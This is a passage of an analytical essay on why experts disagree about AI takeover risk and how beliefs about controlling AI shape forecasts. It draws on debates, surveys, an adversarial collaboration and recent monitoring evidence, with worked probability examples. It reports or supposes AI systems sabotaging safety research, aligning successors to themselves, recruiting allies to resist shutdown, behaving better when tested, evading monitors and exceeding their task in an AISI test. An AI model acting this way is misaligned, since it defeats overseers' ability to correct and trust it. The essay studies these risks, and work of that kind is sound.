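A more recent version of the optimistic argument draws on experience with language models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that AI systems have turned out to be nice and rather naive, and that getting them to do what people intend is "basically happening". In an online debate with a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, he argued that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, learning from their failures as engineers learn from a bridge that collapses.

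This requires that no single new model can seize a decisive advantage over everyone else. Garriga-Alonso expected this to hold because new models need enormous amounts of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been very smooth. He also expected each aligned model to help supervise its successor, which would be less capable than its supervisor for most of the successor's training.

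Some arithmetic shows how much depends on what happens after each failure. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances that successive faults cause a catastrophe nobody can repair, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in n faults is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

In an invented example, developers encounter 20 faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18%. If they learn enough from each fault to halve the danger of the next, the total never exceeds about 2%. But if each fault occurs in a more capable system and is twice as dangerous as the last, the total passes 50% at the sixth fault. All three cases begin with the same small, repairable failure, so we cannot tell from a good record so far which case we are in.

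The Anthropic researcher agreed that current models are quite well aligned and that current efforts are working, but expected the problem to get much harder. If developers used a misaligned model to help design its successor, the model could sabotage the safety research and align the successor to itself, even if it lacked the power to take over the world.

He also argued that AI's abilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps widening and supervision keeps getting harder. A third participant objected that whether the gap widens depends on the unit of measurement, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An index that combines many benchmarks shows roughly steady progress. The objection is fair, but the argument depends on how well one model can supervise the next, which neither the index nor the exponential curve measures.

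### Is AI easy to control?

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Its argument depends little on takeoff speed. It compares AI systems with people, whom societies control moderately well even though parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, by example, reward and punishment. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in an AI system's neural network.

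They do this mainly by gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to all those numbers to improve the system's results. Pope and Belrose argued that if a system were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuits involved and put them to better use. Developers can also reset a system's memory and run the same experiment thousands of times, which no psychologist can do with a person. Pope and Belrose expected control to extend to superhuman AI because each controllable generation can help control the next.

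Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a system's numbers and understanding what they do, and that research on understanding them is slow. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, questioned whether the arguments would apply to AI that learns more as brains do. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily erase it. A system that keeps learning after training would also change during an experiment, so the result might not hold for long. Belrose answered that developers could include this learning in their experiments, and that her argument covers any system they train by adjusting its network directly.

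Byrnes's more important objection was that even if there were an easy way to control AI, he thought a catastrophic takeover would still be likely, because somebody would fail to use it. People want money, fame and military victory, and some will decide that the best way to get them is to build an AI that wants them just as badly. Others may think it unethical to create obedient minds, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or be curious to see what happens. The world would then contain both supervised and rogue AIs, and the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence.

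The chance of takeover in his argument has two parts:

P(takeover) = P(control fails) + P(control works) × P(someone builds a rogue AI anyway) × P(the rogue AI wins).

In an invented example, technical failure has a 2% chance, somebody building a rogue AI has an 80% chance, and that AI has a 30% chance of winning, which makes the total risk 26%. If the rogue AI's chance of winning were 2%, the total would be under 4%. Two people who agree about whether engineers can control AI can therefore differ sevenfold in their risk estimates because they disagree about whether societies can defend themselves.

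Belrose's reply also drew on human societies. She argued that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for thousands of years, and that this is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones. Another participant in the discussion cited the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans as evidence that good people had not controlled bad people well enough. Both are judging an unprecedented situation by the general record of human societies, so their general beliefs about control could well influence which parts of that record they think of.

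The disagreement was also partly a misunderstanding. Belrose explained that the 1% estimate excluded disasters caused by misuse, which overlap with the cases that worried Byrnes.

### Where the arguments divide

These debates involve a handful of people, but *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, examines many more arguments. It covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many guests from AI. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's effects and the premises behind each conclusion. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also filled in premises that the arguments needed but the speakers had left unstated.

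Of the conclusions, 209 were about existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as contradictory. They searched these pairs for incompatible premises and marked the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved the others. The table compares the kinds of premise the speakers disagreed about with the kinds they used.

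| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts caused more than twice their share of the root disagreements, while facts caused only about half of theirs. Values also caused less than their share, which fits what opposing experts found when they debated AI risk for months.

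The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy give estimates of "doom" at opposite extremes. LeCun argued that AI will develop gradually, that people's own AI assistants will block attacks by hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential failure.

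Both consider extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements between them:

- whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure;
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, applies to risks that allow no recovery.

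Four other disagreements all followed from the one about gradual growth.

Yampolskiy's standard of a century without bugs is less extreme than it sounds if failures are unrecoverable. Even a system with a 99% chance of getting through each year safely would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. LeCun could accept that calculation without being alarmed, because he thinks people would repair the failures. Better evidence about how often AI systems fail would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement unless it also showed how bad the failures get.

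LeCun's premise about countermeasures comes closest in the comparison to a general belief about control, since it concerns technology throughout history. His argument relies heavily on this premise, because he uses a record of successful repairs to make a prediction about a machine that may be quite unlike earlier ones.

Koçak and colleagues describe the central question across all the arguments about existential risk as whether AI is something its makers design, and can therefore anticipate and control, or something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways people can't foresee. Ines's and Walter's views fit this description. But ten speakers argued for optimism on the grounds that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which has nothing to do with control. The interviews go back to 2018, and progress since then has weakened this argument more than it has settled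 the question of control.

The study has limits. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had reservations about only four, but they did not check the models' decisions about which disagreements were roots. The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, although the researchers allowed for this in calculating the uncertainty. Most importantly, the researchers analysed what speakers said, which may differ from what persuaded them. If LeCun's temperament made him confident that people find countermeasures, he would still have expressed this as a claim about history, and the models would have classified it as one.

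### A gradualist's warning

Christiano is hard to fit into the pattern of optimistic gradualists. He defended gradual takeoff for years, although in 2022 he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He was also among the relatively optimistic researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

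In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down. Assuming that a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these numbers imply at least a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives in that time.

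One explanation is that Christiano now expects a faster takeoff. He told Patel that people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones. If this expectation accounts for the whole change, he has revised his forecast of takeoff speed but still holds the same view of how speed affects control.

Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can still expect AI to arrive soon or people to handle it badly. In 2018 Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, a claim he later debated with Yudkowsky. If weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists, the world changes sooner than it would if little happened until a sudden jump. A gradualist can therefore expect major changes within three years.

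Several of Christiano's reasons for concern are also about people. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak, so that if one delayed a dangerous system, somebody might steal it. He doubts that companies and governments are ready to notice and respond properly when things go wrong. And he thinks an AI that resisted control could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame, which, as Gibbs reports, would make it harder for a government to shut it down. These are reasons to doubt the premise that people notice failures and remove their causes, and they apply at almost any takeoff speed.

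Christiano has not concluded that nothing can be done, though someone who knew only his risk estimate might think so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now. According to Wells, he also hopes governments will slow development, though he thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. In Polak's terms, he is an influence optimist who is pessimistic about where the world is heading.

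### What the evidence of late 2026 should change

Evidence about AI should change a person's belief about whether AI in particular can be controlled, but only as far as the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will be unable to catch misbehaving AI systems, then learns something that is twice as likely if they will be unable to as if they will be able to. Her odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises her probability to 18%. The same evidence should raise Walter's probability from 80% to 89%, so the two would still disagree.

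The most relevant recent evidence of this kind concerns monitoring, in which developers often have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports tests of leading models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This should lower confidence that developers can restrain a system they have failed to align. It is weaker evidence about whether they can align one, although AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that monitoring matters so much because alignment is still unsolved.

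The finding matters for the argument from gradual takeoff because, if systems become harder to monitor as they become more capable, people will notice a smaller share of failures as those failures get more dangerous, even if progress is perfectly smooth.

The evidence from an incident in the summer is more mixed. During one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is close to what Shah predicted in 2019, since the failure came early, people survived it, and an institution stopped to respond.

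But these measures mostly restrict what agents can reach and make them easier to stop. They do not make the agents try to stay within their task. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies also moved quickly after similar incidents that summer, while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that institutions react to visible failures than that they fix the causes. AISI, whose purpose is safety, also had less to lose by pausing than a company racing its competitors would.

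Other experts have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The good behaviour of current models is evidence against the old expectation that capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. It is weaker evidence about systems that nobody can yet supervise well, and weaker still if models behave better in situations that look like tests.

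In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If so, the absence of a catastrophe so far gives neither Ines a reason to think that developers can control more capable systems nor Walter a reason to think that they cannot.

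## Whether the belief about control causes the forecast

Walter says his P(doom) is 60% because nobody will be able to correct a faulty superintelligence, but he may not know which view came first. Even if a survey found that experts who think AI is uncontrollable give higher risk estimates, at least four explanations would fit that finding.

### Four explanations

Temperament may shape the forecast. Perhaps Walter has always doubted that people control much of anything, and applied this doubt to AI when he first heard of it. If so, a locus-of-control scale that he filled in before he had heard of AI would predict his later P(doom). It should also predict his forecasts about pandemics and climate change, where a lot depends on how people respond, but not his estimate of the chance of a supervolcano eruption.

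Evidence about AI may shape both the belief about control and the forecast. Walter, for example, may have lost confidence in control and raised his P(doom) after reading that AI systems behave differently when they notice a test. If so, experts' confidence in control and their P(doom) should change together when new evidence appears, and experts who have seen the same evidence should give similar answers. Their locus of control should make little difference.

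The forecast may instead cause the belief about control. Someone who decides on technical grounds that takeoff will be very fast might infer that nobody will have time to intervene, and someone frightened by a high P(doom) might start to feel helpless in general. If so, changes in the forecast should come before changes in the belief, and a talk that raises people's P(doom) should also lower their confidence in control, even if the speaker never mentions control.

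Finally, people with certain views may enter certain professions. Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of safety researchers and company engineers how uncontrollable they think AI is and what their P(doom) is, and the two answers are unrelated within each profession. If the safety researchers' average is one standard deviation higher on both questions, the correlation in the combined sample is 0.2. Analysing each profession separately would remove the correlation, but it would not show why the professions differ, since people can choose a job because of their views or adopt their colleagues' views.

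More than one of these explanations may be true. A pessimist by temperament might become a safety researcher, read the evidence that safety researchers read, and grow more pessimistic.

### What correlations can separate

The temperament explanation has a simple mathematical version, the one-factor model, in which a single general belief influences several answers and nothing else connects them. The correlation between any two answers is then the product of their correlations with the general belief. If a general control belief correlates 0.6 with "developers could stop a misbehaving AI system" and 0.5 with "takeoff will be slow", the two answers correlate

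0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

A survey that found this 0.30 would not identify the common factor, because the arithmetic is the same whether that factor is how much someone has read about AI or how soon they expect very capable systems.

In this model, if locus of control correlated at 0.3 with each of two answers, about as high as Mischel thought such correlations usually get, it would make the answers correlate with each other at only 0.09. To produce a correlation of 0.25, the threshold Field used to link two statements, it would have to correlate at 0.5 with both. So if AI experts' answers do cluster strongly, general beliefs about control are unlikely to be the main reason.

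Partial correlation is a way of asking whether a trait still predicts the forecast among people who hold the same AI-specific control belief. Suppose the trait correlates 0.30 with the forecast and 0.50 with the AI-specific belief, and the belief correlates 0.60 with the forecast. The partial correlation between trait and forecast is

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.

Among people with the same belief about controlling AI, the trait does not predict their forecasts. We would expect this if the trait affects the forecast only through that belief.

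These three correlations have at least three possible explanations. People with an external locus of control may simply assume that AI is uncontrollable, and this belief may then bias their forecasts. Or they may be quicker to read reports of safety failures, and the evidence in those reports convinces them. Causation could also run the other way, with a high P(doom) convincing people that AI is uncontrollable, which then makes them feel less in control of their lives.

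In practice, the partial correlation would probably not be zero, because questionnaires measure beliefs imperfectly. If the answers about controlling AI correlated 0.8 with people's actual beliefs, the correlations of 0.50 and 0.60 would shrink to 0.40 and 0.48, and the partial correlation would rise to about 0.13. An analyst might then wrongly report that temperament affects forecasts directly, when the 0.13 came entirely from measurement error in the questionnaire.

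### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing the evidence should bring their views closer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an attempt to do this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well and were concerned about it. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

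The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

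From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while the sceptics made small changes in both directions. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately in a survey at the end.

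The arguments did not cause all of this movement. The project began shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because regulators and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, or were likely to. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely.

These three people provide the study's most direct evidence that a belief about control can cause a forecast. They came to think society was more able to steer AI, and their risk estimates fell. Their belief was specific to AI and they changed it because of the news, so temperament is not needed to explain the change. However, there are only three of them, and the evidence is their own account of their reasons.

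### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four, one of which concerned economic growth by 2070. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

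A good crux has to be reasonably likely and to change the forecast a lot. An event that would terrify everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two requirements in a number called the value of information. Let p be a person's present probability of catastrophe and c the probability of the crux event. Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ if it does not. The value of information is

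c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It measures how much accuracy a forecaster expects to gain by replacing b with a, if a is right.

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her risk estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The value of information for this question is about 2% of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. This was a strong crux by the study's standards. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each participant separately, the median was about 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

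A similar calculation for pairs of people shows whether the answer to a question would bring their forecasts closer together. The best question for this was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake, a sceptic, had a forecast of 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, had one of 22.9% (both names are aliases). A positive finding would widen their disagreement, because Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change. Without such a finding, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Because both thought a negative result more likely, they could expect the answer to narrow their gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

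Among the other participants, most of the expected agreement came from concerned participants who would lower their estimates if years went by without evaluators finding these abilities. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators did find them, but the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance.

### Were the cruxes about control?

Many of the questions were about control over AI systems or over the development of AI, although Rosenberg and colleagues did not sort them that way. The table gives the median forecasts for six of them. The medians in a row can come from different people.

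| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Developers disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
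| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Governments adopt specified AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI research for at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US and China join an intergovernmental body for AI safety | 25% | 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% |

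The concerned group's forecasts depended heavily on control. A solution to alignment would have cut their median risk estimate by more than a factor of ten, and a pause would have more than halved it. A solution to alignment would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast, but the sceptics would have changed their forecasts if shown that AI is harder to control than they thought.

We would expect this if the sceptics already took control for granted, as Ines does. But a sceptic who thought advanced AI would be harmless without any control, as Odile does, would give the same answers. The sceptics' reasons suggest that the group included both kinds. Some expected good safeguards and quick regulation. Others saw no reason why an AI would want to harm people.

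The table does not show what participants thought a pause or a law would achieve. A forecaster asked about a world in which governments had regulated AI might think that the law reduces the risk, but also that governments would have acted only if AI had become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what such events would signal about the risk. They also noticed that concerned participants often did not expect policy events to change their minds much, although policy news changed several participants' minds during the project. People may not be good at predicting what would change their forecasts.

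For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, rather than any of these questions. The concerned group looked to well-known alignment researchers, and the sceptics to superforecasters. The median sceptic would not have changed their own risk estimate if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Even so, the group someone belongs to affects which evidence reaches them, which fits the explanation from professions.

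### What explains the rest of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the short-term questions explained little of the disagreement. They attributed more of it to differing long-term expectations about how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and whether society will respond adequately.

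The last of these is a belief about control. Sceptics argued that governments usually regulate effectively and that people would react to early harm. James, a sceptic, compared humanity to an immune system. He also thought that worried researchers' warnings made a catastrophe less likely, so his low forecast depended partly on their high ones. Concerned participants pointed to near misses with nuclear weapons, slow progress on climate change, and the habit of passing laws only after something has gone wrong. At the end, Blake named humanity's "collective sense of self preservation" as the main disagreement, but no concerned participant named policy responses as their main disagreement.

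But Blake's own forecast did not rest on confidence in control. In a call with Wesley, a concerned participant, Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how this fit with Blake's forecast of about a one-in-a-thousand risk. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a vast number of unforeseen possibilities. Wesley asked why humans should turn out fine in nearly all of them.

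Teshi, another concerned participant, described this difference in default assumptions more formally. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people do the same with what would have to go right for it to survive. In an invented example, if four things must go wrong, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If three things must go right, each with a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, although none of the individual probabilities is extreme.

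A default of this kind could come from temperament, but a general faith that people cope with whatever happens should have kept the sceptics' long-term risk estimates low too. Instead, they gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it by 2045. The thousand-year forecasts are little more than guesses and covered outcomes short of extinction, but the answers suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing.

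### Does a failure to agree point to temperament?

The median forecasts changed very little over eight weeks of discussion. This could have happened because participants were stubborn or because they responded perfectly to the evidence.

A sceptic who moved from 0.12% to 20% would be raising the odds from about 1:832 to 1:4, a factor of 208. If each new piece of evidence doubled the odds, this would take nearly eight pieces, with none pointing the other way. A discussion mostly supplies arguments and facts that well-read people have already seen. Rosenberg and colleagues add that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%.

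The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of the same starting probabilities is doubtful. Rational people who start from different probabilities can hear the same evidence and still disagree for a long time.

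Experts in other fields do not give up their positions easily either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Participants rarely abandoned their original theories, but they often gained a more nuanced view of the problem. The lack of agreement about AI therefore needs no special explanation, such as deep feelings about control.

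The small movement in forecasts counts against the idea that the two groups had only misunderstood each other, but it does not favour temperament over slow evidence as an explanation. It also leaves open where the groups' starting points came from. Temperament could have shaped those starting points years before anyone measured a forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that personality might matter. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, which suggests that they were more conscientious, and some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality questionnaire, and the organisers chose the two groups in different ways. With only 22 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

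### Mindsets or causal models?

Some people who worry about AI think the disagreement is about more than evidence. In their view, many machine-learning researchers have no definite theory of why AI will go well, but assume it will by default and see no need to change anything without overwhelming proof to the contrary. These critics say the researchers are waiting for an unmistakable warning that may never come, and expect very advanced AI to resemble the systems they know. They also say the researchers think about human extinction in the abstract, in a way they would never think about a child's cancer.

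These researchers may also confuse a modest prediction with a cautious decision. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in heavy trucks. Someone who predicts that AI will have only modest effects is being cautious like the accountant, but may need to be cautious like the engineer and prepare for much larger effects than expected.

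The best evidence for this view is that researchers' actions don't match their stated estimates. Nearly half the respondents in the 2023 survey put the risk at 10% or more, but hardly any of them behave as if their field had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. A causal theory of AI cannot easily explain this, because a theory that made people calm should also have made their estimates low. However, some researchers may trust abstract arguments so little that they have no stable estimate, and write down 10% only because they were asked for a number. That would also be a difference in mindset, but it would be about what counts as evidence and have little to do with control.

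The opposite view is that people disagree because they have different models of what causes what. Koçak and colleagues traced most of the root disagreements about existential risk in podcast interviews to causal premises and forecasts. Someone who thinks safeguards improve as fast as AI does will reach a low P(doom) even if they aren't optimistic by temperament.

Causal models may even produce what look like differences in mindset. In the collaboration, the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics preferred reasoning from past cases. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who predicts one needs a theory of why the future will differ from the past.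 Another commenter proposed testing whether concerned people also trust long theoretical arguments about other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may just be attached to the conclusion.

The causal explanation seems to account for most of the gap in forecasts. It accounts less well for researchers who state a high risk and carry on as before. It also doesn't explain why a person finds one causal model more natural than another. Wesley and Blake, for example, had read much of the same material, yet each found the other's default assumption puzzling.

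### A study that could separate the explanations

Such a study would need far more people than the collaboration had. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and count a result as significant if a correlation that large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The number of people required to detect a correlation r is then about

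n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

For r = 0.2, z is 0.203 and n is 194. For r = 0.1, which is plausible for a general trait, n is 783.

In a sample the size of Field's, with 111 respondents, only correlations above about 0.19 are statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.2 would be missed almost half the time. A significant positive result from a sample this small would also exaggerate a weak correlation. If the true correlation were 0.1, the estimate would have to be nearly twice that to reach significance.

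To test whether differences between professions explain the correlation, researchers would need to survey about 194 people in each profession and look for the correlation within each one. They would also need to recruit people who don't normally answer surveys about AI risk, for example by drawing names at random from conference programmes and paying participants well.

Participants should complete the scales for general control beliefs several weeks before anyone mentions AI, since someone who has just written down a P(doom) of 60% may feel less in control of everything. The researchers could use Levenson's scale with extra items on complexity. Later, they would ask separately whether developers can control AI systems and whether society can steer the development of AI, before asking about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and P(doom). A few forecasts about events beyond human influence,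 such as a supervolcano eruption, would show whether people with an external locus of control are more pessimistic in general.

Repeating the questions every six months would help to show whether the belief about control or the forecast changes first. If people who lose confidence in control tend to raise their P(doom) at the next round, but people who raise their P(doom) do not later lose confidence in control, the belief probably influences the forecast. Ideally, some participants would be students who had not yet chosen a field, to show whether those who become safety researchers were already pessimistic. If 30% of participants dropped out, the study would need about 280 people at the start to have 194 at the end.

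Following people over time would not be enough to show whether the belief about control causes the forecast, because a single piece of news can change both between two rounds. An experiment could help. Researchers might give a random half of the participants an account of how countries agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals, and the other half an unrelated text of similar length. The account doesn't mention AI, so if it lowered P(doom), it would probably have done so by making people more confident that societies can control technology. This would show that the belief affects the forecast, but not that it biases it, because the ozone treaty is real evidence about what governments can do.

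Testing for bias requires forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. The participants could also estimate whether a particular parliament will pass an AI law by a given date, or whether a company will repair a reported fault within 90 days. If people with a strong internal locus of control consistently overestimated the chances of success, and those with an external locus consistently underestimated them, general beliefs about control would be distorting forecasts of what people do about AI.

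## How control beliefs enter forecasts of human action and the choice of interventions

A forecast of AI risk depends partly on what people will do about the risk. Governments might restrict development, companies might slow down, and researchers might find better safeguards. Anyone who estimates P(doom) has to guess how likely these responses are, so a belief about whether people can steer AI belongs in the estimate.

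### Two experts who agree about the danger

Leila and Bruno, two more invented experts, agree about the technology. Both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% if governments and companies respond strongly to the danger, and at 40% if they respond weakly. These are conditional forecasts. Leila thinks a strong response is 80% likely, and Bruno thinks it is 20% likely. Their unconditional forecasts, which allow for both responses, are

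Leila: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

Bruno: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%.

Leila and Bruno agree about how hard AI is to align, though someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that Bruno thinks it is harder. They could therefore discuss alignment for weeks without bringing their forecasts any closer. They would do better to discuss how governments have dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals, nuclear weapons and climate change.

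Leila's control belief lowers her forecast, but the belief is a bias only if the evidence does not support it. For example, she might have based her 80% on a general feeling that people sort things out, when the record of similar cases supported only 30%. Using 30% would put the risk at 29.5%, more than twice her forecast.

Some forecasters state the human response they assume. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at several levels of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, and the estimated risk is 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Under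 Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the estimated risk is 75%. Two people who accepted all these estimates could therefore give almost any P(doom) between 7% and 75%, depending on how much political will they expected.

The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, also make their forecast conditional. In *The Problem*, they put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". The number is easy to quote without the condition, but their unconditional forecast could be much lower. For example, if they thought such a response was 30% likely and would cut the risk to 10% (both figures are invented), their unconditional forecast would be about 66%.

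Other experts see the weak response as the main source of the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, David Krueger, called people's inability to solve global coordination problems "the fundamental underlying issue". He compared AI with climate change, where scientists have agreed for decades but governments have failed to act together effectively.

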